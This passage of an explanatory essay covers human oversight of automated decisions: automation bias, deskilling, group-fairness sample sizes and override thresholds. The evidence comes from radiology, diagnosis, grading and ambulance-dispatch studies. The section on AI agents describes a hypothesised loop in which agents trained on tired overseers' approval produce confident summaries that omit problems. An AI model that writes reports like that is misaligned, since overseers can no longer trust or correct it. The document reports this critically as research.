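*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people are more likely to miss a signal the rarer it is, and that they check an automated system less as its failures become rarer. The second finding fits the link that Sterz and colleagues drew between reliability and automation bias.

A visible failure can restore some of users' caution, but not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people working with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code. Participants caught silent defects, which cause no visible error, more often when the defect came right after a visible failure. This effect was weaker when the agent produced a correct result in between. One participant, after learning that they had failed a task, began to suspect traps and checked the next round more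 thoroughly. Users of an agent that rarely fails visibly get few such reminders to check. Participants also checked less when they had little time, when little was at stake, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect.

The opposite mistake, overriding correct advice, also becomes more harmful. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws partly on 2025 work by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, concentrates on this mistake. When a system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. The article cites examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people underestimate the systems and want to contribute something, especially when they are legally responsible for the result.

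The imaginary dispatcher shows the same pattern. The software alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 calls. After her overrides, six of those remain and she has added 49 of her own. Her overrides may still do more good than harm if the 14 mistakes she prevented were serious enough. An overseer can both check too little and override too much. If she can hardly tell the rare bad output from the rest, she will miss most of the bad ones, and most of the outputs she does reject will be sound.

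*Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared how 127 people used a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants consistently got less out of the aid than they could have, and they used it less efficiently as it became more useful. This supports the worry that people waste good advice. The experiment was too short to measure how often people catch a rare error after an aid has worked flawlessly for months.

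### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system deteriorates. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that the system was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was seriously wrong.

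Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Guessing would have given about 50%, because half of the recordings in each block were normal. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected. They accepted the other 42%.

Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants with advice did better than the system alone but worse than this unaided baseline, so wrong recommendations must have led some of them to abandon correct answers. Committing to an answer first did not prevent this. In the last block, participants who had done so scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others.

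Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted afterwards, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors doubted themselves before the system because they had been told it was highly accurate.

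The first block suggests the opposite mistake, rejecting sound recommendations. The system was 90% accurate, but participants using it were 81% accurate. This average means that they rejected between about 10% of the nine sound recommendations, if they all missed the one bad one, and about 21%, if they all caught it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of success. People using the system should do better than the system alone, or they should do at least as well as people working unaided. The participants failed the first test in the first block and the second test in the other three.

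A real system would probably not collapse within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be even harder to notice. But doctors can normally examine the patient and look at other results, which would give them more cues than a recording does. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or habit may have contributed to the decline. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block from that of the wrong recommendations.

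### Doctors who could see the results

The participants in the heart-sound trial had to rely on their own judgement of each recording. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors better evidence. For each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", the doctors decided whether to give a new drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well in both groups.

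In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of those labelled "less sensitive". They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the "less sensitive" ones. Within the experiment, this mistake harmed the health of the "less sensitive" patients and was unfair to them as a group. For every 100 of them, about 34 fewer than in the other group got a drug that raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, which comes to about 17 lost recoveries.

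In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

Following the labels made it harder for doctors to discover that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. That explanation works less well for the "less sensitive" group in the second experiment, where the average doctor treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, and could have seen that treated and untreated patients did equally well. Vinas and colleagues think people also tend to infer that a treatment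 works when treatment and recovery are both frequent. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the system more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI, did not rely on the labels significantly more than the others.

The researchers recruited the doctors through an online platform and could not verify their profession. The doctors also had no medical history to work from and no information about whether the AI system had been validated. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and this is usually sensible. An overseer looking for faults in a classification has to act differently, for example by sometimes departing from it to see what happens. Doing this with real patients raises ethical problems.

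### How much overseers differ

The averages in these studies hide large differences between people. Dobolyi and colleagues studied these differences in face recognition, where software often proposes a match between two photographs and a person confirms or rejects it. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), they gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared human judgements of facial similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test. For some systems, the level of agreement with people also differed between Black and white faces, and the size and direction of this difference varied by system.

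Dobolyi concludes that an organisation should measure how good a person is at the task, just as it would test the software. He says the average person "may not be better than a specific model". An organisation that assigns whoever is free to check matches may therefore get an overseer with a low d′, meaning a poor ability to tell true matches from false ones, whose objections would mostly add noise.

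However, the study measured how often people agreed with the software rather than how well they caught its errors. If people with excellent face recognition see the same similarities as the software, the same lookalikes may also convince them. A less able person would disagree with the software more often, but mostly when it was right. To find out who makes the best overseer, researchers would have to show people a mix of the software's false and correct matches and calculate each person's d′.

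### Unfairness that one case cannot show

A sufficiently able person could find a false match by comparing the two photographs, but unfair treatment of a group often cannot be seen in any individual decision. Suppose the ambulance software ranks 10% of urgent calls too low when the caller has a local accent and 15% when the caller has a foreign one. A dispatcher who finds that a foreign-accented caller was ranked too low cannot tell from that call that the error is unfair, because two-thirds of the errors in that group would have happened even at the lower rate. She could correct every such error she noticed, and so protect each patient's health, without learning that the software was treating the group unfairly.

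To see the difference, someone has to compare error rates over many calls. The number of calls needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The constant 1.960 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that the test would wrongly report a gap in 5% of cases where none exists. The constant 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real. For error rates of 10% and 15%,

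n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683.

The test therefore needs about 680 urgent calls from each group. With only 100 from each, it would detect the gap about one time in five. Detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% would take only about 200 calls per group, while 10% and 11% would take almost 15,000. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, software invited three of ten women and four of ten men, which is too small a sample to show much. If the true long-run rates were 30% and 40%, the same formula gives about 350 applicants of each sex as the number needed to establish the difference.

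Real groups are rarely equal in size. If one urgent call in 20 comes from a caller with a foreign accent, the comparison needs about 8,300 urgent calls, including about 415 from callers with a foreign accent. A dispatcher who handled ten urgent calls per shift and worked 220 shifts a year would take almost four years to hear that many. She would also have to remember them accurately, and the provider would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

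This is why Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to aggregate monitoring, in which people review data collected over days or weeks. To compare groups, these people need the software's rankings, the group each caller belonged to, and evidence of how urgent each call really was, such as the hospital's diagnosis. The dispatcher's corrections cannot replace the diagnosis, because she may find foreign accents harder to understand and so notice fewer of the software's mistakes in those calls. A count of her overrides could then make the two groups look equally well served.

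An overseer can detect some unfairness from a single case. She would recognise it if the software listed the caller's nationality as the reason for a low ranking. A dispatcher who hears "chest" but reads "dress" in the transcript has found a likely cause of the software's trouble with accents, and could report it after one call. She would still not know how often the error happens, or whether callers with a local accent on a poor line fare just as badly.

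## How automated advice changes the overseer's judgement and skill

When a frightened man's call reaches a dispatcher, the software has already ranked it level B on her screen. Her job is to check that ranking, but seeing it can influence what she listens for and how urgent the call seems. Over months, working with the software may also change how well she judges calls without it.

### How advice acts on a judgement

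Advice can work as an anchor, a starting point that people then adjust too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Without a ranking, the dispatcher would ask how urgent the call is, but once she sees a level B, she is more likely to ask whether anything justifies changing it.

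Researchers can measure this pull by asking people for an estimate before and after they see the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the dispatcher first rates a call's urgency at 80 out of 100, then sees that the software rated it 50, and settles on 65. Her weight of advice is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the software's rating, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

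A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If her estimates and the software's are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is

s² / (s² + a²),

where s is the typical size of her own errors and a that of the software's. If her errors are usually twice as large as the software's, she should give its advice a weight of 0.8. But if the software handles foreign accents badly, and its errors on those calls are twice as large as hers, the best weight is only 0.2. A dispatcher who learned from thousands of ordinary calls to use a weight of 0.8, and then used it for everyone, would serve most callers well. She would also pass on most of the software's errors about the callers it understands least.

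Automated advice also affects where overseers look for evidence. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists looked at it less often and for less time, and the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. An overseer who hardly looks at the evidence is unlikely to correct the system, however good her judgement.

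Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing. The dispatcher accepts a level B by doing nothing, but to change it she has to find a reason, use a few of her 20 seconds and perhaps explain herself to her manager if the crew finds a healthy patient. Mitchell and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which an AI agent asks for permission to continue so many times that its users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

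### Following bad advice and missing what the system did not flag

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on bad advice, such as approving a helicopter for a sprained ankle because the software recommends one. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not alert her, as the radiologists did when the AI missed a cancer. Warning overseers to treat recommendations sceptically might prevent some errors of commission. It would do less to prevent errors of omission, because the overseer has no recommendation to doubt and would have to search every unflagged case herself.

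The best-known study measuring how wrong advice affects radiologists is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images, and gave them suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
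|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, but almost none when they were right. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which can lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman. But even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These figures compare different mammograms, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 without advice.

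A hospital would struggle to see this weakness in its overall results. If the system were wrong in 2% of cases, and radiologists' accuracy with correct and incorrect advice stayed the same, inexperienced radiologists would be right 78.5% of the time and very experienced ones 81.6%. The overall difference would be about three percentage points, compared with 26 in the cases the system gets wrong, where oversight matters most.

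### Following the advice that fits

Overseers can also follow advice when it matches their existing views and question it when it does not, which is called selective adherence. A dispatcher who believes that people from a certain district exaggerate their symptoms might accept every low ranking for callers from there, but carefully check low rankings for other callers.

Uneven correction by the overseer can create unfairness that the software did not have. Suppose the software ranks 100 urgent calls too low in each of two equally large districts. If the dispatcher corrects 70 of the errors in one district and 40 in the other, 30 remain in the first and 60 in the second. Ordinary automation bias would have let errors through at the same rate in both districts.

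The experimental evidence is mixed. Participants who judged teachers' performance tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern in a similar experiment held later, shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits.

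### Doctors trained to question AI

If automation bias came mainly from ignorance about AI, training should remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

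Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

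Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so these averages probably understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model.

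The course did not make doctors immune to wrong automated advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The result may also not be specific to automation, since wrong information from any source could have the same effect. For example, a doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial did not test this explanation, because no doctors in it received the same errors from a human source.

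Doctors may believe a system's wrong information because it comes from a machine, or because it is plausible and they are short of time. The reason matters little to a hospital that only wants to know whether doctors will catch the system's mistakes, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors about machines may help in the first case, while in the second they may need better evidence or more time per case.

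### The same wrong mark from a colleague or from a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether teachers respond differently to a wrong mark when they think it came from an AI rather than a colleague. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had.

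They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, a distance they called the fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points.

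| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers believed the mark came from an AI system. That percentage is based on a difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for the teachers' subject, region, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between harsh and lenient marks.

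The label added a fairly small amount to an already large gap. Even teachers who were told that the harsh mark came from a colleague, and who had a list of correct answers, ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise without seeing a 5, so it cannot show how much of that gap came from the anchor and how much from teachers' ordinary marking habits.

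When the mark was harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. For marking at least, this partly answers the objection that wrong information from any source would mislead people just as much. The title of Monash University's press statement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too general, because teachers rated the AI grader lower than the human one on ability, fairness and responsibility, and did not defer to it more when the mark was lenient.

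The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is hard to follow because they also report that teachers considered the human grader more able than the AI in both versions. Teachers answered the questions about ability after giving their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

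The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and not significant among the others. An employer might choose people who are confident with technology to oversee an AI system. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and had far more help finding the right answer than a real overseer would.

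### Why the direction of an error matters for rights

A harsh mark denies a pupil credit she has earned. Many automated decisions that threaten fundamental rights, such as an unjustified debt notice, a refused benefit or a false match with a police database, are harsh in the same sense. If overseers correct harsh outputs less when a machine produces them, human oversight protects the people who most need it less well.

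The average result would not show this. In the experiment, after teachers' corrections, the lenient marks were still further from the fair mark than the harsh ones, under either label. A school that added up all the errors might therefore conclude that its marking was a little generous, but one pupil's undeserved points do not compensate another whose mark was still 1.6 points too low.

When several protected interests are at stake, the same error can be harsh for one person and lenient for another. With the Basque courts' tool for partner violence, a score that is too high can restrict a suspect's freedom without good reason, and one that is too low can leave the victim in danger. An overseer could fail either person, depending on whether they tended to defer to severe or mild scores. Greek teachers' marks cannot be used to predict which way a judge would lean, but they are a reason to test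 overseers with errors in both directions and report the results separately.

### Good advice that people reject

People also make worse decisions when they reject correct advice. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, some with access to GPT-4 and others with conventional resources only. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on diagnosis with AI, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%.

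An overseer who simply approved every diagnosis the model gave would have done better than these doctors. The scores do not show how much of the model's advice the doctors rejected. Some may have disagreed with correct answers, while others may have asked only about details and never seen the model's full diagnosis. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so rejecting their diagnoses without good reason may now do more harm.

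The radiologists in the mammography experiment made both mistakes. The inexperienced ones departed from about 20% of the right suggestions, and they corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. If they rejected no more wrong suggestions than they corrected, their d′ was

z(19.8%) − z(20.3%) ≈ −0.02,

so they would have been unable to tell good suggestions from bad. For the very experienced group, the same calculation gives z(45.5%) − z(17.7%) ≈ 0.81. The true values may be higher, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. With so little ability to tell the suggestions apart, simply asking the inexperienced group to trust the system less would have made them reject more of both kinds.

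Doctors benefit from good advice in some tasks. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. One plausible reason for the contrast with GPT-4 is that a doctor can judge a marked spot by looking at it, but has to go through the whole case again to check a proposed diagnosis.

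Distrusting all automated advice is therefore a poor defence against automation bias. An overseer who ignored the colonoscopy software would avoid its false alarms but miss some growths it would have shown her. Sánchez considers the benefits of AI in such detection tasks better established than the harms of relying on it, because the evidence for the harms comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

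### Whether unused skills fade

An overseer who relies on good automated advice for years may slowly lose the ability to judge without it, either by picking up the system's particular mistakes or by practising less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting on how people absorb an AI system's bias. Warnings about the system's errors reduced the effect.

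The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

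Before they had the software, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it is real, an overseer's unaided judgement can weaken within months, while the clinic relies on her to notice what the software misses.

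However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks the groups probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how many they find.

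Other measures in the same data are less alarming. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the software arrived and in eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they do not show that doctors missed more of the most serious cases.

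Loss of skill is only one possible reason for the decline, and three months seems a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less distance across the colonoscopy image when they used detection software. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may search less when working without the software, even if they could still recognise every growth they looked at. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

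In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the effect as "skill reallocation" rather than loss. They say that doctors who no longer have to search every image for growths can pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as reaching blind spots and deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether doctors improved at these other tasks, so it is no better evidence for reallocation than for loss. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials to test whether the effect is real.

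A longer study found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas became better, even in examinations without the software. Weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. This study was also observational, covered a single centre, and had developers of the software on its research team. The two studies leave open whether working with the software weakens doctors' skills, but they give hospitals a good reason to measure performance without it regularly.

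### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents will make the loss of skill much worse, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice and know less about the current situation as an automated system takes over more of their work. The operators still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need practice and knowledge.

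Agents add to this problem because they carry out many steps, often faster than a person can follow. A programmer who has an agent write code must keep track of its plan, the tools it uses and the changes it has made, while also pursuing her own goal. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

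Poor oversight could then make the agents harder to oversee. Companies often use people's approval as a signal when they train or evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a long, awkward one that mentions problems. If training rewards whatever gets approved, later versions will produce more of the confident summaries, even if no developer intends it, and overseers will find it still harder to notice what is missing.

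One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate the results of a search, but they have to authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. But rapid improvement could also make agents' mistakes rarer, in which case more oversight failures would not necessarily cause more harm. The amount of harm would also depend on how serious the remaining mistakes were.

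Mitchell and colleagues' argument is plausible, but some parts of it have better support than others. Developers do report fatigue and inattention. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from studies of other kinds of work, including the disputed colonoscopy study, and mostly concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who only oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop between tired overseers and training "potential" and present no measurements of it. A company could test for it by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether overseers catch fewer of them with each new version of the agent.

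## Weighing safety, health and fundamental rights against one another

An overseer who has noticed a problem and kept her own judgement still has to decide what to do about it. The ambulance dispatcher suspects that the software has ranked the frightened caller's mother too low. She has to weigh the mother's health and the caller's equal treatment against the safety of the crew and other road users.

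To make this decision, the dispatcher has to estimate how likely each harm is, decide how much weight each interest deserves, and apply the same weights to every other call. Data can answer factual questions, such as how often the software under-ranks callers with accents. How much danger a crew should face to reach someone who may be having a heart attack is a value judgment, and a paramedic and a patient may disagree about it even if they accept the same data. Applying the weights consistently requires no new facts or values, but people find it hard over hundreds of calls.

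Two dispatchers may treat the same call differently because they disagree about the risk, because they give different weights to safety, health and fundamental rights, or because one of them is tired. Their manager cannot tell which from the decisions alone, but needs to know, since better data would settle a disagreement about risk but not one about weights.

### A threshold for overriding

Decision theory has a simple rule for combining a probability with weights. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and let C stand for the cost of a mistake. Accepting the output has an expected cost of p × C(missed error). Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong override). Overriding is the better choice if p is higher than

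p* = C(wrong override) / [C(wrong override) + C(missed error)].

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so they can be in any unit. Suppose the ambulance service gives a missed emergency a weight of 9 and a wrong override a weight of 1, for the crew's wasted journey. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. But a needless level A response also endangers people on the road and may delay an ambulance for another patient. If each of these risks adds 1, a wrong override has a weight of 3 and the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25.

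The dispatcher thinks there is a 0.15 chance that the software has ranked the mother too low. She should override the ranking if only the wasted journey counts against doing so, but accept it if the road risk and the delay to another patient count too. Fairness could make overriding the better choice again, because the service might decide that a missed emergency is twice as bad if it results from the software's trouble with an accent and so also denies the caller equal treatment.

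| Costs included | Wrong override | Missed error | Threshold | Mother's call (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency and wasted journey | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | Override |
| Also road risk and delay to another patient | 3 | 9 | 0.25 | Accept |
| Also unequal treatment of the caller | 3 | 18 | 0.14 | Override |

Some people would object to the last row, because a heart attack is equally bad whoever makes the call. They could make equality a condition, requiring the same threshold for every caller, instead of weighing inequality as a harm. Callers with accents would still get more overrides, because the software makes more mistakes on their calls, which raises p.

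The rule makes disagreements visible, but it does not specify where the numbers should come from. It also requires someone to measure a crew's injuries, a patient's death and unequal treatment on a single scale, which many lawyers and philosophers would refuse to do.

### How courts weigh rights

Courts usually weigh rights without numbers, through proportionality analysis. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A court first asks whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim. It then asks whether the measure is suitable for achieving that aim, and whether it is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, it asks whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the right, a step lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense.

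Suppose the ambulance service orders dispatchers to move every call they find hard to follow up to level A. The order has a legitimate aim, since it would save lives and help callers whose words the software misinterprets. It is also suitable, because it would catch calls like the one about the mother. But it may not be necessary. If one more question would usually clear up the misunderstanding, the service could achieve the same aim without sending so many crews out at speed.

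The override threshold has no counterpart to the test of necessity because it compares only two options, and a third can be better than both. Suppose asking the man where his mother feels the tightness would settle the matter, and the delay has a loss of 1. If a wrong override has a loss of 3 and a wrong acceptance a loss of 9, accepting the ranking has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, so the dispatcher should ask the question. If a wrong override has a loss of only 1, overriding has an expected loss of 0.85, and she should send the ambulance without asking.

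The last step of proportionality analysis still requires a difficult comparison of unlike things. Ferrigno and colleagues call the comparison of benefits and harms a qualitative judgement that depends on the context and on the values of the people affected.

### Rights that nobody may trade

Proportionality analysis applies only to rights that the law allows governments to limit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits proportionate limits on most rights, as long as a law provides for them and they leave the essence of the right intact. But the ban on torture has no exceptions, even for the sake of safety.

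Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to human dignity in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. Shooting down the airliner could easily lower the expected number of deaths, since the passengers would probably die anyway.

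An absolute right therefore limits which options are available. Giving it a very high weight in the formula for p* would not have the same effect, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. Ferrigno and colleagues assume that rights are not absolute, so their method does not cover absolute rights. An organisation that uses it would first have to remove the options that the law forbids.

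Many people also refuse on moral grounds to trade away certain values, which psychologists call protected or sacred values. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. They judged him more harshly if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they judged him more favourably if he took a long time.

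The dispatcher's choice mostly resembles the one between the two boys, since lives are at risk on both sides. But an ambulance service that published weights of 3 for a needless high-speed drive and 9 for a missed emergency might still face outrage for putting a number on people's lives. It may prefer to tell dispatchers to "use their judgement". They would then make the same trade-off on every call without guidance, and nobody could check their weights.

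### Settling conflicts in advance

Ferrigno and colleagues propose that organisations resolve foreseeable conflicts between rights before they use an AI system. They distinguish two ways courts balance rights. In case-by-case balancing, a court decides only the case before it, while in definitional balancing it also states a rule for when the same solution should apply in future.

They combine definitional balancing with defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information overturns it. An organisation would first describe the situations in which it plans to use the system. For each one, it would list the rights at stake, note which the system promotes or harms, and rank them by priority. In one of their examples, health takes priority over data protection when someone's life is in danger. In another, public safety might justify police use of facial recognition under certain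 conditions, but evidence that the system targets minorities would defeat that justification.

For the control room, such a rule might be that a dispatcher should move a call up to level A if the transcript is unclear and the caller may be describing trouble with the heart, breathing or consciousness. An exception could apply when only one ambulance is free. Doctors, crews and patients' representatives could debate the rule for months, and the dispatcher could then apply it in seconds.

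The more formal parts of the proposal are less convincing. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest a score for a system's overall effect on rights, in which the right in place x on a list of y rights has a weight of y/x. On a list of three, the first right has a weight of 3, the second 1.5 and the third 1. If the organisation added two minor rights to the bottom of the list, the first right's weight would rise to 5, although it had become no more important. Their logic also moves to the next right on the list if the system harms the one above it. This determines which right to protect once the harm has happened, but not whether the harm was justified, so the organisation still needs the proportionality analysis to answer that harder question.

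The paper presents a conceptual framework and leaves a full formal model to future work. It does not test whether rules of this kind improve people's decisions.

### Applying the same weights every time

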